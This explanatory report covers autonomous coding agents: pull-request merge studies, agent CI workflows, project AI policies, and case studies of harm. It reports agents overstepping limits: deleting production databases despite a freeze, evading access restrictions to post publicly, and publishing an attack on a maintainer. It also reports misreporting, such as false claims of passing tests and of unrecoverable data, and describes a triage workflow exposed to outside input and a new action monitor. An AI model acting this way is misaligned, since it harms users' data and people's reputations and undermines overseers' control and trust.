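In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li and Zhang (2025) collected over 456,000 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Agents submitted code faster than people, but maintainers accepted their code less often. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that this result came from comparing work in the same popular repositories. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since most of the agents were less than a year old at the time.

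Studies from 2026 mostly still find that projects merge a smaller share of pull requests from agents than from people. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), projects merged 76.8% of 31,268 closed pull requests by agents and 82.8% of 6,135 by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports a similar merge rate of 77% for 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects up to November 2025. The rate varied from 38% for Devin to 90% for Codex.

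Differences in code quality may explain only part of that range. If a developer reads an agent's code first and opens a pull request only when satisfied, the project will probably merge it. An always-on agent is more likely to open a pull request after every attempt, including the failed ones, so its merge rate could be lower even if its code is just as good.

People can also often merge their own work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent pull requests with 953 human ones that the same maintainers reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's, and about 95% of the approved ones in each group were merged. Of the pull requests that nobody else had approved, 61% of the people's were still merged, usually by their author, compared with 12% of the agents'. If merges by the author don't count, the merge rates are 39% for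 agents and 35% for people, which isn't a significant difference. Much of the gap in merge rates therefore reflects who is allowed to merge, although the lower approval rate suggests that reviewers also like agents' work less.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers 211,985 pull requests for the files that configure servers and networks. Within the same repository, the merge rate for agents' pull requests was 2.1 percentage points lower than for people's when the agent wasn't disclosed, and 8.4 points lower when it was. Reviewers may be harsher on work they know comes from an agent, as the Repairnator team feared, or contributors who disclose an agent may leave more of the work to it.

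These studies group pull requests by agent, account or disclosure, not by what started the run, so the merge rates can't show how maintainers treat work that agents start on their own. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, for example, identified Codex's work by branch names beginning with "codex/", which don't show whether a developer typed a request or a schedule started the agent. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* lists autonomy levels among the possible causes of the gap that future research should examine.

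A merge is also weak evidence that a person examined the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible exchange of feedback and no commits by a reviewer in 79% of the 364 merged agent pull requests it examined. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% of agent pull requests with a recorded review were reviewed only by other agents. People may have read some of this code without commenting.

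Agents' merged code doesn't seem to be worse than people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often or less often. The comparison doesn't cover work that reviewers turned down. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* lists the most common reasons agent pull requests were rejected: reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or their builds or tests failed. Duplicates could be a bigger problem for always-on agents.

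### Agents that start from GitHub Actions

Workflow files list what can start an agent, so studies of them come closer to measuring self-initiated work. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched about 197,000 active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found that 6,345 of them, about 3%, had at some point set up a coding agent in GitHub Actions. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%.

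Of the 9,265 agent workflows still in place, about 38% review changes, 34% triage issues, and only 6% implement changes. Teams seem to prefer jobs in which a mistake leads only to a bad comment or a wrong label. The triggers only partly separate prompted from self-initiated work, since a comment that triggers an agent can be a prompt. The workflow files also don't show how often each agent ran or whether anyone used the result.

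*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examines the instructions in 288 files for GitHub Agentic Workflows. About half told the agent to investigate something, such as a failed build, and a third told it to change code, documentation or other files. In the OpenVINO project, for example, an agent investigates every failed check on a pull request and posts one comment with possible fixes. In OpenMS, an agent looks for notable changes from the past week that are missing from the changelog and opens a pull request to add them.

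The project for the .NET runtime, Microsoft's platform for running programs, uses three agents. Every 12 hours, the first investigates CI failures and files issues. The second reads the issues and either opens a draft pull request or asks the people responsible for the relevant code to help. Once a day, the third reviews what the other two produced and how maintainers responded, then proposes changes to those two agents' instructions.

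In one case, maintainers rejected the repair agent's attempt to change a cryptography test that applied to one platform. In response, the feedback agent proposed a rule to send such cases to the experts on that code, and the rule took effect only after a person approved it. Khelifi and colleagues don't use the example to measure how often the repairs succeed.

For the main kinds of maintenance work, the best available results come mostly from the older bots:

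| Task | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Dependency updates | Projects merged 70% of Dependabot's ordinary updates |
| Security fixes | Projects merged about 75% of Dependabot's security updates |
| CI repair | Maintainers merged 5 of the 12 patches Repairnator's team proposed in 2018 |
| Documentation | Projects such as OpenMS use agents for it, but the surveys don't measure results |
| Issue triage | About a third of agent workflows do it, but the surveys don't measure accuracy |

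Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 10% of repositories with agent workflows remove them all within a month and 44% within a year. Another 174 repositories removed them on the day they added them. These figures probably overstate how many teams gave up, because moving an agent to a workflow shared between repositories looks like removal. Some decisions also covered many repositories at once, as when Pulumi dropped a Copilot set-up file from 33 of its repositories. Still, teams don't seem to see these agents as permanent the way many see Dependabot.

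Teams that keep an agent often have to revise its instructions. Of 348 workflow files that Khelifi and colleagues followed, 78% received edits in their fourth month. But the sample included only files with at least 120 days between their first and last change, so it excluded any that worked well and never needed another edit.

### What companies report

Cursor says it runs hundreds of automations an hour, which shows heavy use of its own product but not how many runs produced something useful. Ma adds that Bugbot has caught "millions of bugs" since its launch and that the security reviewer has found multiple vulnerabilities. Neither claim comes with a false-alarm rate or the share of reports that led to a fix.

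Ma also describes how Abhishek Singh uses automations at Rippling, a software company. Singh puts meeting notes and to-do items into a Slack channel during the day. Every two hours, an agent reads them together with his pull requests, issues and Slack mentions, removes duplicates and posts a dashboard. Other automations at Rippling handle incident triage, weekly status reports and the handover between on-call engineers.

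These uses are believable, and most involve sorting information rather than changing code. A wrong entry on Singh's dashboard wastes a little of his time, and he can correct it himself. But the account gives no figures for time saved or errors, and Cursor chose which customer to describe.

Tal Peretz, co-founder of Runlayer, makes the boldest claim, telling Cursor that his company moves faster than teams five times its size. He doesn't say how he measured this. He credits Runlayer's own tools as well as Cursor's, so the quotation advertises both companies.

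### Five months with agents on eight repositories

In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026), published in December, software developer Dan Holloran describes a Mac mini that starts Claude Code five times a day to work on his own projects. The projects include a blog, several web apps and a command-line tool.

Each run begins with a coordinating agent that puts the work in a fixed order:

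1. Repair any repository whose main branch is failing its checks.
2. Fix open pull requests that fail CI.
3. Respond to Holloran's review comments.
4. Work on open issues, starting with the highest priority.
5. Turn follow-up ideas from earlier pull requests into new issues.

The coordinator gives each task to a worker with a fresh copy of the code. The worker runs the repository's checks and then sends its changes to a separate reviewing agent, which sees the code but not the worker's reasoning. They repeat this until the reviewer finds no more problems.

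Holloran merges everything himself. The workers use their own GitHub account, which can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them. The system asks for his review only after CI passes, and each pull request lists the checks that ran and the review findings the agent decided to skip. He reads the skipped findings first. When the coordinator needs a decision from him, it writes a numbered question in a file instead of guessing.

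One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 of them (92%) within a few hours. That merge rate is higher than in any of the large studies, but it comes from a single run that he picked as an example, and he doesn't give totals for the five months. If he spent three hours on all 36, he had five minutes for each, so he must have relied heavily on the automated checks.

His agents also do both prompted and self-initiated work. He says they build features he filed the night before, which are delayed requests. Repairing a broken main branch and inventing new issues from earlier ideas are closer to self-initiated work. Because he owns the repositories, he can quickly judge whether a change is what he wanted. A maintainer of a large project would need longer and might have to ask colleagues.

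The failures he lists are mostly technical. Workers reported that tests had passed when they had failed in CI, logins failed without an error message, and agents working at the same time interfered with one another. After he made repositories private, the system used up a month's allowance of CI time in 11 days. He also says he got a trust boundary wrong, in a case involving strangers' comments and leaked access tokens.

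The coordinator has written 98 notes about what went wrong and how to avoid it. Some of these correct earlier notes that turned out to be false, including two rules about which CI failures to ignore. This supports the earlier concern about agents relying on bad notes. Holloran doesn't report how much time he spent maintaining the system, so we can't tell whether it saved him any.

### Rules for other people's agents

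Developers who turn on an agent in their own repository deal with the results themselves. When someone runs an agent on another person's project, the maintainers have to do extra reviewing they didn't agree to, and many have responded by writing rules.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from popular GitHub repositories. About 83% allow or encourage AI-assisted code and 15% forbid it, but 67% require a high level of human involvement, such as a person reviewing, understanding or testing the change. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 dated from 2026.

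Some policies distinguish using AI from letting it act alone. The code editor Zed doesn't accept contributions from autonomous agents, and Bitcoin's main software project says such agents shouldn't open or drive pull requests. Several projects name OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, in their policies. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, threaten to ban any account that sends pull requests in bulk like a bot, even if a person owns it.

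Hora and colleagues conclude that projects still largely forbid autonomous agents, and in practice this is about right. Explicit bans make up only 13.8% of the 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions, or about 26 cases. But an agent that opens a pull request before anyone has read the code would also break most policies that require human involvement.

Accountability is a related problem. In 2018, an Eclipse project told the Repairnator team that it could accept code only from contributors who had signed its licence agreement, and a bot can't sign one. Today, 43% of the policies hold the human contributor responsible for AI-assisted work. This works when a person sends the pull request, but it is less clear who is responsible when an agent chose the project and wrote the code itself.

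The bans are hard to enforce because maintainers often can't tell how a contribution was made. The llama.cpp project has a file that tells agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. An agent that reads the file may obey, but nothing forces it to. More often, projects close poor pull requests quickly and ban the people who send them. PocketBase, a small database project, went further and temporarily accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators, which also shut out people who had written good code by hand.

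Projects can also loosen their rules. Hora and colleagues found one project, NetBox, that replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with instructions for agents. Their earlier survey of 118 policies found that 78% were permissive. The share was slightly higher in their later survey, but that sample was larger and included other kinds of projects. Maintainers seem to object less to AI-written code itself than to contributors submitting it unchecked.

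### The same work with and without a prompt

Ogenrwot and colleagues suggest combining their data with AIDev to compare pull requests from agents that start in CI with those from agents that developers use interactively. This would be useful, but the tasks would differ. Developers probably prompt agents to do work they care about and expect the agent to handle, so a higher merge rate for prompted work could just reflect those choices. DeepSeek's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prompting either, because it compared two ways of organising an agent's work.

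A project could learn much more by assigning incoming bug reports at random. Half would go straight to an always-on agent. The other half would wait for developers, who could give them to the same agent, with the same model, tools and permissions, or leave them alone. The project would then compare the outcomes of all reports in each group, including those that never led to a pull request.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 bug reports, one for an always-on agent and one for an agent that waits for a prompt. The always-on agent opens 60 pull requests, and the team merges 36. Developers prompt the other agent on 30 of its reports, and the team merges 27 of the resulting pull requests. The prompted agent has the better merge rate, at 90% compared with 60%, but the always-on agent fixes nine more bugs.

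The comparison also has to include people's time. If each pull request takes 15 minutes to review, the always-on group needs 15 hours of reviewing and the prompted group needs 7.5. But developers in the prompted group also have to read all 100 reports, which adds 5 hours at three minutes each, for a total of 12.5. The always-on agent takes 2.5 more hours of people's time and fixes nine more bugs, or about 17 minutes for each extra fix. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the bugs, so the team should also record how serious they were, how long customers waited and how many fixes it later had to reverse.

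All the pull requests should come from the same account, and the developer who wrote a prompt shouldn't review the result. Otherwise, reviewers might judge the same code differently because they know a colleague asked for it.

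## Cases of harm, with and without a prompt

A trial like this could compare bad fixes and wasted reviewing time, but with a few hundred bug reports it might not record a single serious accident. The evidence on serious harm comes from individual incidents that someone chose to write about. In each incident, it matters both whether anyone asked for the run and whether anyone asked for the action that did the damage.

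### An angry blog post about a maintainer

In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request on Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. According to Simon Willison (2026), it proposed a small speed improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request.

Shambaugh explains in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the project reserves such issues for people who are learning to contribute. He had spent longer writing this one up than he would have spent fixing it. The project also wants any new code to have a person behind it who understands the change. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him calling the closure routine.

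The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw. It replied with a link to its blog, where a post of about 1,100 words attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and described the project as a "social experiment". In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator says they told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. They also told it to set up its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and replying to comments. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They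 say they didn't order the attack or read it before it went online. Afterwards they told the agent to act more professionally and kept it running for six more days.

Nobody can verify an anonymous statement, so the operator may still have ordered the post. GitHub activity data show that the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack 8 hours in, which Shambaugh considers good evidence that it was acting on its own. But the operator could have sent it a message at any point. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These estimates come from the target of the attack, though he also lists the evidence against his preferred explanation.

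The agent's instructions may have contributed even if nobody ordered the attack. A file describing its personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the lines appeared.

If the operator had typed a request for this speed improvement, the pull request and the rejection would probably have been the same, but a person working in a session would then have seen the rejection and decided what to do about it. Self-managed reminders made it easy for this operator to walk away. The operator also turned down chances to step in, telling the agent to stop asking when it reported comments.

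### A triage agent that anyone could start

Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, added a workflow to its GitHub repository on 21 December 2025 (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*). Whenever any GitHub user opened an issue, Claude analysed the issue and could run commands while doing so.

The triage workflow could read the code and write on issues, but it couldn't push changes. However, the set-up also exposed the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, and Cline didn't deal with it until he made it public 39 days later. The company then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active.

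On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. It was the same as the previous version except that it installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who downloaded it. The damage was therefore small, but whoever had the credential could have published harmful code.

The lack of a prompt mattered more here than in the matplotlib case, because strangers could decide when the agent ran. If a maintainer had started each run by hand, they might have noticed an odd-looking issue and not run the agent on it. But a maintainer with 30 new issues to triage might have run the agent on all of them without reading any.

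Cline removed its AI triage. Rizwan says any future automation will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands. That doesn't rule out agents that start on their own, so the company seems to have concluded that the agent's access was a bigger problem than its starting without a prompt. Cline also replaced the long-lived credentials it used to publish the tool, and staff must now test that a revoked credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page.

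### Databases deleted during sessions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything.

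Lemkin had started this work himself, was following it closely, and had explicitly forbidden changes. But this freeze was only an instruction to the model, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce it. The product also used the same database for development and live data. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for assuming the two were separate.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but he did, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a way to roll back database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim. The agent had also written that it "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, and much of the coverage repeated this. This explanation, like the reasons an agent logs for declining work, may not give the real cause.

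Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. It also improved its restore function and announced a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubts that the planning mode is a real code freeze.

A similar deletion happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small software company. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the founder, Jer Crane, had given a Cursor agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of the system. The agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Crane's account in Information Age. Few people could read, understand and stop a command in that time, so watching the agent wouldn't have helped much.

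### The disputed outage at AWS

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in December 2025 that affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four unnamed people described a 13-hour interruption that began after engineers let Kiro make changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening, and called the result foreseeable.

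Amazon blames user error. It says someone misconfigured a role (the set of permissions a person or program works under) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about it. A spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

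The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did. A role with too much access would explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. If the newspaper's sources are right, someone either approved the deletion or had allowed the agent to act without asking. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production systems, which would help with either problem.

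The Financial Times reported that AI tools had contributed to two outages. Amazon says the second didn't affect AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in the company. Too little is known about the second incident to compare it with the other cases.

### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, got past the restrictions meant to block outside access, and opened a public pull request.

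OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. The harm was slight, and the other participants arguably benefited from the idea. The same behaviour would have been much more serious if it had involved a customer's data.

OpenAI had started this run for a particular purpose and had said where the results should go. A second set of instructions, in the material the model was working with, caused the problem. An always-on agent may face such conflicts more often because it reads text from many people.

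OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed actions to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine. It did no harm only because it timed out before it ran. OpenAI has since restored limited access and reports no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards.

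### What the cases have in common

| Case | Trigger | Scope | Supervision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Reminders the agent managed itself | Its own GitHub account and a public blog | An operator who told it not to ask | Public attack on a maintainer |
| Cline | Any GitHub user's new issue | Issues and commands, with release credentials exposed | No reply to a warning for 39 days | Unauthorised release, available for about 8 hours |
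| Replit | Lemkin's prompts | The live database | Lemkin, during the session | Data deleted, later recovered |
| PocketOS | Crane's prompt | The live database and backups | No approval before the deletion | Database and backups deleted |
| AWS | Engineers, according to the Financial Times | Part of a live service | Disputed | One service interrupted in one region |
| OpenAI | An internal evaluation | Public GitHub, despite restrictions | Monitored internal use | Internal result made public |

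In four of the six cases, a person or a company had asked for the work, so the lack of a prompt can't explain the harm in general. But nobody had asked for the harmful action itself. Lemkin didn't want the database deleted, and OpenAI didn't want a public pull request.

Access beyond what the task needed explains the harm better than whether the agent was prompted. Triage doesn't require anything that exposes release credentials, and a routine task in a practice environment doesn't require access to live data. This pattern partly follows from how the cases were chosen, because an agent can't do damage without access, and many agents with too much access have presumably never harmed anyone. But the remedies also support this explanation. Replit separated its databases, Amazon tightened production access, and Cline ruled out commands and was the only one of the three to remove a trigger.

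The Matplotlib case fits this explanation less well, because the operator wanted the agent to keep a blog, so publishing was part of its task. But nobody read its post about a named individual before it went online. Most of the other cases also lacked a separate check just before the harmful step. Lemkin was present, but the agent could delete the data without waiting for his approval.

An AI agent can contribute to an outage without taking any action itself. Amazon says that one outage on its shopping site involved an engineer following bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

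Six publicised cases can't show whether self-initiated runs are more dangerous than prompted ones, because the total number of each kind of run is unknown, and so is the number of unreported incidents. If four incidents came from 10 million prompted runs and two from 1 million self-initiated runs over the same period, self-initiated runs would be five times as risky per run. With 5 million self-initiated runs, the risk would be equal.

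Some kinds of incident also get more publicity than others. The matplotlib post became news because a program had apparently written it, whereas an angry post by a rejected human contributor would have attracted little attention. An agent that quietly introduces a pricing error is much less likely to make the news, even if the error costs more.

### Who answers for an act nobody asked for

When requested work goes wrong, the obvious person to contact is whoever asked for it. If the agent started on its own, responsibility could lie with whoever wrote the standing rule, the account owner, the reviewer or the vendor. Legal liability will depend on the country and the contracts, but a team still needs to decide who will explain what happened, repair the damage and turn the agent off.

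When an agent causes harm under a standing rule, the person who wrote the rule should usually be held responsible first. People write standing rules so that an agent can handle situations they haven't foreseen. MJ Rathbun's operator says they never told the agent to attack anyone, which may be true, but they gave it a broad task, let it publish and told it not to ask. Even if the agent made its own instructions more combative, the operator had left the file editable and could have read it.

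An operator can take away an agent's access to the blog, require approval for each post or switch the agent off. In a comment, the agent's account wrongly argued that the operator should be excused because a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little with an agent except add a note to its prompt. After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, the account became inactive on GitHub.

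Outsiders often have only the account to go on, and the crabby-rathbun account didn't reveal who was behind it. Shambaugh contrasts this with an Ars Technica article about the attack, which contained AI-generated quotations that he had never said. The news site admitted the error and the reporter apologised, so readers knew whom to blame. Shambaugh wants requirements that AI agents be identified, their owners be traceable and their operators be liable, with platforms obliged to enforce them. Tracing an owner wouldn't settle who was at fault, but if nobody can be traced, deciding fault has little practical effect. Inside a company, the account's owner is easy to find but may not have written the rule the agent acted on.

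Reviewers can be held responsible only for the changes they receive. Shambaugh, the reviewer in the matplotlib case, did his job by rejecting the code. The deletions never went through a pull request. A reviewer who approves a change that an agent started on its own may be the first person to have thought about it, which gives them more responsibility than they would have for a colleague's work. But it would be unfair to hold them fully responsible if the team sends them more changes than they can read.

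A vendor should answer for unsafe defaults and for limits that don't work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible, and NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. That was appropriate, since Lemkin had no way to enforce the freeze. A user bears more of the responsibility after giving up a safeguard that works. Another developer, Grigorev, lost data in an incident with Claude Code after safety checks that should have prevented it were removed, and he told Fortune (2026) about his own mistakes. Amazon was both vendor and user in the AWS case, so calling the outage a user error protected the product's reputation but didn't make the company less responsible.

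Sometimes no model provider is well placed to notice a problem. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

Suppose an always-on agent changes an online shop's checkout page so that it accepts expired discount codes. The developer who wrote the standing rule the agent was following should explain why it could change prices, and anyone who approved the change should explain how they missed the mistake. If the team had blocked the agent from that code and the block failed, the vendor should answer for the failure. If the developer has left the company, someone else should already have taken over the rule or switched it off.
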